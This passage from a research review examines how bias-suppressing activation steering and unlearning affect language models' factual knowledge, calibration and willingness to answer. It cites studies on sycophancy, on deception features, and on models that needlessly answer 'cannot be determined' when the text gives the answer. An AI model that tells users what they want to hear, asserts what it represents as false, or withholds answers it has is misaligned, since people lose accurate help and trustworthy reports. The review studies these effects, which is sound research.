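Random fluctuation also raises a root mean square, because squaring makes every change positive. But noise alone would produce about as much benefit as harm. The harmful share for epistemic integrity is well above half, which suggests that steering against bias makes models somewhat less truthful or less faithful to what a user wrote.

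It is less clear how much of this is a loss of truthfulness, because epistemic integrity combines 790 TruthfulQA questions with a second dataset of 110 prompts that test whether a model distorts a user's opinion while rephrasing it. If all the harm came from TruthfulQA, the typical loss there would be 2.7 × √2, or about 3.8 points. But four changed verdicts on the rephrasing prompts would produce a figure of 2.6 on their own. The average loss on TruthfulQA is therefore between zero and a few points, although single combinations of model and method could have lost more.

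Steering against bias improved and worsened hallucination almost equally. It changed hallucination rates in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B in ways that Siu and colleagues describe as unpredictable. When they steered only on prompts resembling those the steering was meant for, Qwen became much worse at detecting contradictions within a given text.

The benchmark's closest test of particular facts is a set of short questions in its hallucination tests, with answers from Wikipedia. These models answer few of them correctly. Even when the researchers steered to improve this score, no setting got above 15% on the validation questions. If a model that answers 13% correctly lost a tenth of those correct answers, its score would drop by only 1.3 points, so a real loss of facts would be easy to overlook.

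Steering against bias has side effects and only a modest benefit. It never closed more than 20% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. A model that starts at 80% would therefore gain at most 4 points, about as much as it typically loses on moral judgement.

Results for one model also didn't reliably predict results for another. For DIM, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement on bias was 6.9 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.5 in the 3-billion version and −2.8 in the 1.5-billion version, where the projection made bias worse. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may explain why side effects differ so much between models, but their experiments don't test this.

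### Side effects on other stereotypes and on coherence

Chand and colleagues tested whether reducing one bias makes others worse. They applied four methods (projection at one layer, projection at five layers, a debiasing prompt, and BiasEdit) to ten models with between one and seven billion parameters. Each method targeted gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they measured all four biases with StereoSet.

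StereoSet's stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. Its coherence score is the percentage on which the model prefers at least one of those two to the unrelated sentence. A combined score multiplies them:

combined = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the experiments, but it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements of untargeted biases. Targeting race lowered the average combined score by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession. Targeting profession also made the average score for profession worse, lowering it by 3.2 points.

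These averages are weaker evidence than they appear. Each covers 40 runs, and the drops for profession barely reach statistical significance. With 16 pairs of targeted and measured bias, chance alone would produce about one such result. The averages also don't show what projection does on its own, because they pool all four methods and BiasEdit's results varied far more than the others'.

Projection did surprisingly poorly, lowering the targeted stereotype score in 14 of 40 runs when applied at one layer and in 17 when applied at five, which is no better than chance. The prompt lowered the score in 18 runs and BiasEdit in 29, although BiasEdit had the advantage of training on StereoSet examples. Projection's poor results may be partly because the researchers computed the direction from the last layer's activations but also projected it out at earlier layers. A direction that captures gender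 in one layer may not capture it in another. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well projection works when the direction is fitted to the layer where it is applied.

Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, with larger drops in the smaller ones. In one BiasEdit run, an untargeted stereotype score improved a great deal while coherence fell by more than 20%. The combined score can hide this trade-off, since a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets the same 72 as a model with a coherence of 80 and a stereotype score of 55.

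A fall in coherence is a sign of severe damage, because the unrelated sentences are easy to reject. For example, the unrelated sentence that follows "My neighbor is Hispanic" is "Dogs have funny tails". A model could lose the information that kings are male, or which jobs women mostly do, and still reject that sentence every time.

Religion scores showed both the largest improvements and the largest declines when steering targeted another bias. Chand and colleagues think models may represent religion in close connection with race and gender, which is plausible because texts often discuss them together. But the religion part of the test has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points. The researchers note that this could have exaggerated the effect.

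### Whether prompting has fewer side effects

Prompting, like steering, can also affect a model's answers on untargeted subjects. Durmus reports a test in which the researchers put an opinion about abortion in Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt and then asked it about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when the prompt generally supported abortion rights and 51% of the time when it generally opposed them. The figure was 41% when the prompt strongly supported abortion rights, so stronger support didn't lead to fewer anti-immigration answers. The researchers concluded that neither steering nor prompting was clearly better.

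A much larger comparison favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts per method. It measured how clearly the concept appeared in the model's answers and how much performance the model lost on tests that included MMLU, TruthfulQA, BBQ, mathematics and fluency. Its formula keeps the sign of each change, unlike SteeringSafety's main formula.

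Any activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. In the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 2, but its average loss on the other tests was 0.12 after normalisation. Methods that learned their intervention through training generally balanced concept expression against side effects better than simple methods such as difference of means.

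Yang and colleagues also found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as steering got stronger. This is consistent with Anthropic's MMLU results staying level over a range of steering strengths, because steering that doesn't change answers to multiple-choice questions may still do damage elsewhere, for example by making responses less fluent or relevant.

Like AxBench, this comparison tested adding concepts to the model's answers, not removing stereotypes. Debiasing prompts also have side effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, they made models deny true differences between groups. The tests in this comparison would mostly not detect that loss of accuracy.

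### Could MMLU detect the loss of these facts?

There is good evidence that moderate steering against bias does little harm to general knowledge. Zara Siddique and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives* (2026), found that steering vectors for reducing bias lowered MMLU scores only slightly, and by less than fine-tuning did. Siu and colleagues used other tests of reasoning and found a typical change of less than one point. They also gave four models questions about long documents, and no steered score moved by more than 6.1 points. The long-document result is less reassuring for Llama-3.1-8B, because it got only 26% right before steering, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score had little room to fall.

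MMLU is a poor test of whether suppressing a gender direction has damaged a model's factual knowledge about gender, because few of its questions depend on that knowledge, though it is a reasonable test of whether the model still knows law, chemistry and history. Suppose 1% of the questions depend on facts about gender, and the model answers 80% of those correctly. If steering destroyed this knowledge completely, the model would have to guess among four options, and its accuracy on those questions would fall to 25%. Its overall MMLU score would fall by only 0.55 points.

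Partial damage would barely change a model's MMLU score. After Veloso and Schütze's edit, Llama lost the right answer on about 10% of their factual prompts. If a model lost the right answer at that rate on 1% of MMLU's questions, its score would fall by about a tenth of a point. Ten samples per question, as in Anthropic's experiment, might not be enough to detect a drop that small.

Scoring by accuracy hides even more, because a multiple-choice answer changes only when another option becomes more likely than the right one. If suppression lowers the probability of "he" after "The king laughed because" from 95% to 60%, "he" is still the most likely option and the score stays the same. But the model would write "she" or "they" far more often when generating text by sampling from those probabilities.

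Researchers could detect some relevant losses with MMLU if they reported its subjects separately. Some questions in medicine and law, for instance, depend on differences between social groups. An average over all 57 subjects can hide a change in the answers to these questions because it includes thousands of others that have nothing to do with social groups.

The small MMLU losses are therefore compatible with the damage to factual knowledge about gender described in the previous section. Neither Anthropic nor Chand and colleagues tested separately whether their modified models could still answer that a king is male or that most nurses are women. A direct comparison would require steering one model against gender bias, at a strength that leaves its MMLU score unchanged, and then asking it those questions.

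## What suppression does to truthfulness, confidence and willingness to answer

Suppose an engineer suppresses a gender direction in a model that correctly answered that most nurses are women. The model now answers that about half are, or that it can't tell. The change could have any of four causes.

| Cause | What has happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge lost | No usable trace of the statistic remains | Probes, new wordings and multiple-choice questions all fail, and the model relearns the fact no faster than one that never knew it |
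| Knowledge present but unread | The statistic is still in the activations, but later layers don't use it | A probe placed after the intervention finds the fact, but the model gets every wording of the question wrong |
| Knowledge withheld | The model could answer but refuses, or replies that it can't tell | The model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question without an "unknown" option |
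| Falsehood asserted | The model represents the right answer but states a different one | A probe shows that the model represents its own statement as false |

Removing the intervention is the easiest check, but it doesn't distinguish between these four causes. If the engineer suppressed the direction only while the model ran, the weights never changed, so the right answer will come back whichever cause was responsible. This shows that the suppression caused the failure and that the stored knowledge survived, although the fact may have been missing from the activations during the suppressed run. After a weight edit, the engineer needs a copy of the old weights to run this check.

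A model is honest when what it asserts matches what it internally represents as true, so it is clearly dishonest only when it asserts something it represents as false. A model that has lost the statistic and answers "about half" is wrong but honest, and a refusal asserts nothing. "The text doesn't say" is harder to classify because it is a claim about the text. If the text gives the answer and the model represents it, that reply both asserts a falsehood and withholds the answer.

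### Why answers can't show whether knowledge is gone

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tried several of these tests on small models known either to contain certain facts or never to have learned them. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of 108 invented people, then used unlearning (further training meant to remove chosen knowledge) to stop the models from giving the cities of 48 of them. In some models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts had to remain there while the upper layers learned not to produce them. Other models were never trained on the 48 facts.

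The table shows how well each test separated models with hidden facts from models that had never learned them. Each figure is the chance that a random fact scores higher in a model with hidden facts than in one that never learned them, so 0.5 means the test is no better than guessing.

| Test | Separation |
|---|---|
| Answers to the wordings used in training | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to new wordings | 0.51–0.58 |
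| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Prediction read directly from the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Gain on other forgotten facts after relearning half of them | 0.65–0.80 |

Rephrasing the questions hardly helped. Offering options didn't help either, since Kaleem scored answers by which of 12 cities the model gave the highest probability, much like a multiple-choice test. A model may still have a fact even if it answers a rephrased question wrongly, though a right answer is good evidence that it does.

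Probes can also fail to detect knowledge that a model still has. After Kaleem applied two standard unlearning methods to Qwen3, probes identified the right city in only 10% to 17% of cases, compared with 10% for a model that had never learned the facts. Yet when the unlearned models were retrained on half of the forgotten facts, they recovered the other half much more readily than a model that had never learned them. Similarly, concept erasure with LEACE guarantees that linear probes for the erased concept will fail, even if nonlinear traces of it survive.

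GPT-2 models that had never learned the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9, while those with hidden facts gave it −28 or −46. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rank the true city below the others, so a very low probability suggests that the model still contains the fact and is suppressing it. But general damage can cause part of such a drop, since one of the two standard unlearning methods also lowered the probability of correct cities for people whom no model had learned about. Kaleem also used very small models and invented facts, and tested unlearning rather than the suppression of a social concept.

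### Wrong answers without refusals

An early steering study showed that a model can get facts wrong without refusing to answer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) held a sparse autoencoder feature for refusal at a high value so that Phi-3 Mini would refuse more harmful requests. This amplifies a feature rather than suppressing it, but it works on the activations in much the same way.

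| Strength of the refusal feature | MMLU | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the damage. On MMLU, the steered model was much more likely to choose option C than any other, which suggests that at least some of the knowledge was still there but no longer determined the choice. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could do even more damage. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The harm therefore seems to come from strong feature steering in general rather than from steering refusal in particular.

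Suppressing a model's tendency to make things up can also interfere with its true answers. Researchers working on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then tried two ways to return hallucination to its original level.

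| Intervention | Accuracy on the new facts | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | – |
| Steering against hallucination while the model runs | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Steering during training only | 79% | Little change |

Steering during training pushes the model towards hallucination while it learns, which reduces the training pressure to change the weights in that direction. The steering stops when training ends. This method still lowered the score on the new facts by 14 points, but that is only a quarter of the loss from steering the finished model.

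The researchers suggest that new facts and hallucinations are similar for the model, because both involve stating something outside its original training data. If so, a hallucination direction would partly be a direction for stating unfamiliar things. Steering at run time left the facts in the weights. But the test only checked whether answers matched the facts, so it counted "I don't know" the same as a false answer. The drop in the MMLU score suggests that steering did more than make the model cautious.

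### When a model stops answering

Steering can also change how often a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence and let it abstain. Across 500 questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The weights stayed the same, so a large change in how many questions a model answers need not mean that it has gained or lost knowledge.

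Refusals can hide stereotypes as well as facts, so a model that declines to answer can look unbiased when it isn't. *Silenced Biases* used steering to make models refuse less often, which exposed unfair preferences that safety training had concealed.

BBQ uses two types of questions to separate appropriate caution from a failure to answer. An ambiguous question might describe a man and a woman talking outside a hospital ward and ask which of them is the nurse. The options are the man, the woman and "cannot be determined", and the last is correct. The disambiguated version adds that the man has just finished his nursing shift and the woman is visiting her father, so the correct answer is the man, even though that goes against the stereotype.

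Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is the product of two quantities:

ambiguous score = share answered × (2 × stereotyped share of answers − 1)

Here, "answered" means the model named one of the people. The score for disambiguated questions uses only the part in parentheses, so it excludes every "cannot be determined" reply. A model that always gave that reply would score a perfect zero for bias on ambiguous questions but get every disambiguated question wrong.

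Li and colleagues tested suppression on all 11 BBQ categories, using the difference between mean activations on stereotyped and other answers as the direction. In their main comparison, on Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell in every category. In the religion category it fell only from 0.075 to 0.072, while the share of questions the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by the share answered shows that the stereotyped lean among the questions it answered grew from about 0.09 to 0.15, which almost cancelled out the effect of answering less often.

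The researchers also report that the disambiguated score decreased in eight categories. In four of those, it was already below zero and fell further, which means a stronger lean against the stereotype. In total, four categories ended up closer to zero and six further from it.

In a separate test of 1,500 disambiguated questions from six categories, where the text gives the answer, the intervention moved 20.8% of answers to "cannot be determined". It moved 23.1% of answers to ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't give the answer, so the shift was nearly as common when the answer was available. In the religion category, 83.2% of disambiguated answers moved to "cannot be determined", and accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

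These results come from harsh interventions. A strength of 1 would be ordinary projection, but Li and colleagues' main comparison uses 8, a setting they call a stress test. This reverses the activation's component along the direction and multiplies its size by seven. At that strength, Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.8%. Changes in the answer rate explained more than half of the change in measured bias in only 17% of 99 configurations, and the median share explained was 4%.

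Suppression can also reduce a model's bias without making it answer less often. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of suppression lowered the disambiguated score in all six categories tested and hardly changed how often the model answered. In Qwen, at least, much of the lost willingness to answer was avoidable. Li and colleagues computed another direction from how each option's score responds to small changes in the activation. Suppressing this direction at the same strength changed the rate of "cannot be determined" by only half a percentage point, and accuracy on disambiguated questions rose from 48.3% to 49.3%.

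Prompts can have the same effect. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that warning models about bias often made them choose "unknown" even when the text gave the answer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that debiasing prompts raised accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on disambiguated ones. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an instruction to abstain raised the "cannot be determined" rate on age questions from 2.1% to 23.4% and lowered the rate of stereotyped answers from 52.1% to 32.4%. Answering less often would have caused more than half of that drop even if the model's preferences had not changed.

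### Truthful answers and honest ones

Suppression might also make a model state falsehoods that it represents as false, or stop it from doing so. TruthfulQA alone can't show whether this happens because it compares a model's answers with the facts, not with what the model represents. The small average losses that SteeringSafety recorded in its truthfulness category could reflect either lost knowledge or dishonesty.

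*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a 2023 post, reports that subtracting a sycophancy direction from Llama-2-7B's activations improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, while adding it made them worse. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The direction was the average difference in activations between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, on questions of opinion such as whether companies have too much influence on research. For example, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you when the direction was added, and that you would be fine when it was subtracted.

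None of the examples used to find the direction had a true or false answer, yet suppressing it affected the model's answers to factual questions. The author's explanation is that the model represents the truth but departs from it to match what people tend to believe. If so, suppressing the direction made the model more honest. A commenter offered a simpler possible explanation, which is that pushing the model in an unrelated direction might have a similar effect. TruthfulQA questions often have two prominent answers, a popular one and a true one, and any push might move the model from one to the other. The commenter suggested testing unrelated directions for comparison. The author also notes that the model gets some questions wrong because it doesn't know the answer, and suppression can't correct those errors.

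*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments that suppressed or amplified sparse autoencoder features for deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, several at a time. The model scored 44% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions when the researchers suppressed these features and 20% when they amplified them. The model scored higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 question categories they could compare.

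The gap is large, but the results section compares suppression only with amplification, not with the unsteered model, so amplifying deception may have lowered the score without suppression raising it. After a prompt that told it to focus on its own processing, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when the same kind of features were suppressed and 16% when they were amplified. The researchers suggest that the features may control honesty in general, but nobody can check the claims about consciousness against a known answer. The TruthfulQA result could also occur if the features affect how readily the model repeats popular misconceptions. To measure honesty, the researchers would need to probe what the model represents as true on each question and compare that with its answer.

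### Measuring calibration

Suppression can also make a model less reliable without changing its answers, by changing the probabilities it assigns to them. A model is well calibrated when these probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the typical gap. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and weight the gaps by the number of answers:

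ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. The result depends on how researchers group the answers into confidence bins, so some studies use a smoothed version without bins.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event happens with frequency q, the expected score of a forecast p is:

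q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that only more information about the individual case could remove. The second is the penalty for a forecast that differs from the true frequency.

Suppose 87% of nurses in some population are women, and a model has to predict whether a randomly chosen nurse is a woman.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
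| 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.87 | 0.113 |
| 1 | 0.130 |

Forcing the forecast to 0.5 more than doubles the expected error, and all of the increase is avoidable. When an intervention makes the model answer 50% to a statistical question, it makes the model wrong. Treating men and women alike doesn't justify an even split, because the question is about the workforce.

This doesn't mean the model should guess a particular nurse's gender. In the table, predicting with complete certainty that the nurse is a woman scores almost as well as predicting the true frequency, even though it is wrong about every man. The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities. It doesn't determine how high a probability must be to justify a statement about someone, which was the issue in the base-rate debate.

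The probability a model gives "she" after "The nurse laughed because" is a prediction about how the text continues. If calibrated, it would match how often writers use "she" there, which may differ from the share of nurses who are women.

Calibration measures can also detect damage that doesn't change accuracy. In the earlier two-signal example, projection lowered the probability of "he" for a king from 88% to 67%. "He" was still the likelier pronoun, so accuracy would stay the same, but the Brier score for that answer would rise from about 0.01 to 0.11.

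### The few measurements after an intervention

Most direct measurements of calibration after steering come from studies that tried to improve it. In Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, two small models first answered factual questions and then stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers found ten components in each model that pushed stated confidence up. They either steered these components or held them at a fixed average, and did so only while the model was stating its confidence, so its answers didn't change. These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of questions about particular facts:

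| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, dose 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, dose 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, dose 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Components held at an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Suppressing overconfidence greatly improved calibration, although in Qwen a moderate dose worked better than a high one. In Llama, holding the components at an average gave the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than steering did, which shows why it helps to report both measures. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, very close to Llama's result. The intervention may therefore have made Llama state nearly the same confidence for every answer, which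 would be well calibrated on average but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steering with a concept less directly related to confidence has had weaker effects. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) found directions that separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, then steered Llama-3.3-70B towards ambiguity. On open-ended questions, smoothed calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.458, but so did a score for how well the answers matched the correct ones, from 0.554 to 0.504. Light retraining without steering did much better, with an error of 0.127 and an answer score of 0.628. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, steering reduced overconfidence only slightly.

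Steering can create doubt without a good reason. In one example, Nikas and colleagues asked a steered model when the current Dalai Lama was born. It replied that the question was slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the word "current" specifies which one.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) had better results from steering along a learned direction for correct answers, which improved both accuracy and calibration in three models. Steering therefore doesn't always harm calibration. But these studies steered along directions for confidence, ambiguity or correctness, so they provide little evidence about the effects of suppressing a direction for gender or race.

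That evidence seems to be missing. Yang and colleagues' comparison of steering methods uses 15 measures, including bias, truthfulness and general knowledge, but not calibration. Unlearning research has the same gap. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) computes expected calibration error, but only to adjust its test of whether a model still has a fact, not to measure whether unlearning changed the model's calibration.

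*Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found that models were more confident in false answers caused by social bias than in other false answers, and almost as confident as in correct ones. Suppressing a stereotype could therefore improve calibration by removing confident errors, or worsen it by lowering the model's confidence in definitional facts. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) adapted ECE to measure gender differences in how models interpret pronouns, and found that Gemma-2 was the worst calibrated of six models. They did not measure how suppressing a gender direction changes a model's calibration.

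## What unlearning experiments show about damage to nearby knowledge

The experiments on gender found shared neurons and lost facts in the same models. But the researchers didn't vary how many neurons the two kinds of knowledge shared, so they couldn't show that sharing causes the loss. Unlearning research comes closer because one experiment compares models that separate two topics to different degrees. This research covers topics such as biology and Harry Potter rather than stereotypes, which limits how far its results apply here.

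### How unlearning works

An engineer starts with a forget set of text that contains the unwanted knowledge and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. Further training then changes the weights so that the model gets worse on the forget set but stays good on the retain set.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, usually while lowering it on the retain set:

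total = loss(retain) − λ × loss(forget)

Training minimises this total, and λ sets how much damage to the retain set the engineer will accept for more forgetting. Because −log p has no upper limit, the forget term can dominate the total and ruin the model. A weighted version multiplies each token's term by p^α. With α = 0.1, a token the model still predicts with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.99, while one it predicts with 1% confidence gets 0.63, so training concentrates on what the model still knows well.

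Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations instead of predictions:

total = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + a‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is its value before unlearning, u is a random direction, and c and a are constants. The left-hand term pushes activations on forget texts towards a meaningless vector, and the other term keeps activations on retain texts at their original values.

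RMU looks a little like steering, but the engineer chooses examples instead of a direction. Steering along a direction, or projecting it out, applies one formula to every text while the model runs. In unlearning, training finds whatever weight changes fit the examples. These changes can affect forget texts and retain texts differently, which plain projection can't do, but they are permanent, like any weight edit.

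### A controlled test of cause

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tests whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. The researchers trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the training text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment formed an "adjacent" group, and everything else was the retain set.

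The models differed in how they had learned biology. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. During the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, biology articles could change only these reserved parts. In this phase, the researchers also switched the reserved parts off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Three measures of the distance between activations on biology texts and on other texts increased with the length of the phase, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

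Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularisation. The last of these retrains a model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their old values. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the least separated model than in the most separated ones.

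| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

RMU did very little damage in any model, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence, so a fourfold difference in its damage is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% special training also did as well under RMU as the most separated models, which breaks the pattern. The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing, because the separated and less separated models formed two distinct groups. Weight divergence doesn't use the forget set in its loss. It makes the model lose whatever the retain set doesn't refresh, which may be why separating biology helped less.

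Unlearning damaged knowledge of adjacent topics more than knowledge of retained ones because the adjacent topics were closest to biology and no method included them in training, so nothing repaired the damage as it occurred. Many facts about gender would be vulnerable for the same reasons if an engineer unlearned a stereotype and used general text as the retain set.

The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure could have changed more than entanglement. Localisation is a likely candidate, since the procedure concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of neurons and heads, and that alone might make it easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level of separation, so some of the differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance.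 The experiment is still better evidence of causation than a correlation between overlap and damage in a single model.

### Damage falls with distance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage spreads in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They measured the model's perplexity before and after each unlearning run on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from other topics. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a higher value means worse prediction.

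For both models and all three unlearning methods, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on the same topic and least on other topics. Under gradient ascent without a retain set, Llama's perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. Gentler methods did far less damage, but they also raised perplexity on the forget set less, by under 1.7-fold.

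The researchers then asked the Llama model multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

The model lost three or four points of other knowledge for every ten points of unwanted knowledge it lost. This side loss differed by only 0.7 points between the same topic and other topics, so distance from the unwanted knowledge mattered less in this test than in the perplexity results.

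Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning. They defined a ratio:

damage ratio = log(perplexity rise on the test texts) / log(perplexity rise on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage on the test texts as on the forget set. Llama's averages above give ratios of 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. A statistical model given only the texts and their simple features, such as how similar the test texts were to the forget set, explained 82% of the variation in this ratio for topics left out of its training. Three such models explained between 57% and 71% of the variation on one further topic held back throughout. The relation between the two sets predicted the damage better than the properties of either set alone.

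The effect also appears within a retain set. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget facts about well-known people, such as the title of Stephen King's first novel. They measured how close each retained item was to the forget set in the model's activations, and how much the model's answer to it worsened. Answers worsened most for the items closest to the forget set.

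Their method therefore draws nearby items more often during training. It ranks all retained items by distance, with the closest ranked first, and gives each a sampling weight:

weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / m)

Here m is the number of items that count as near, and β is the largest extra weight. If m is 200 and β is 2, the item ranked 50th gets a weight of 2.5, and every item from the 200th onward gets 1. Adding this step raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the score for forgetting barely changed. Both results are far below the original model's 87.6, so training on the nearest facts recovered only part of the loss.

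### General tests miss most of it

Xu and colleagues also ran MMLU on each model, so we can directly compare the effects on neighbouring facts and general knowledge. These are some of their results for Llama3-8B. A lower score on target facts means more forgetting. NPO is a more stable relative of gradient ascent, RULE is an earlier reinforcement-learning method, and KARU is Xu and colleagues' own method.

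| Method | Target facts | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| KARU | 23.7 | 67.7 | 63.5 |

RULE lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 26 points but did not change the MMLU score. MMLU missed this drop even though both scores came from the same model, and the same weakness makes it a poor test of damage to gender facts. Some of the 26 points may be due to refusals rather than lost knowledge. RULE and KARU both start from a model trained to refuse questions about the targets, and the score on neighbouring facts counts words shared with the right answer, so a refusal counts as a failure.

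TruthfulQA can be even less informative. Following earlier work, *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) used TruthfulQA questions as the retain set for three of four unlearning methods, and also used TruthfulQA scores to measure what those models had kept. A good score then shows only that the model retained material it was trained on during unlearning.

The researchers took keywords from the harmful texts that the models had unlearned and generated harmless questions about them. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They report that the answers to 75.2% of these questions got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, although the original model could answer them. A separate search found questions on less related subjects, and 98.7% of those got the lowest score. The search rewarded questions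 that made the unlearned model fail and kept only the most successful, so the 98.7% doesn't measure how common the damage is. The worst answers were typically incomplete or gibberish, which suggests that the model had broken down on these subjects more than that it had lost particular facts.

### When well-connected facts are the first to go

Unlearning tends to do more damage to retained facts that are closer to the forget set. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised 2026), Shah, Hu and Le found that which facts survive within the forgotten topic depends on the unlearning method. They made four models unlearn either the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators from 2000 to 2010, and tested whether well-connected facts were easier or harder to remove.

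For each topic, they built a network that linked people, places and things mentioned together. They scored a question by the names in it:

connectedness = Σ (mentions of the name) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central figure)

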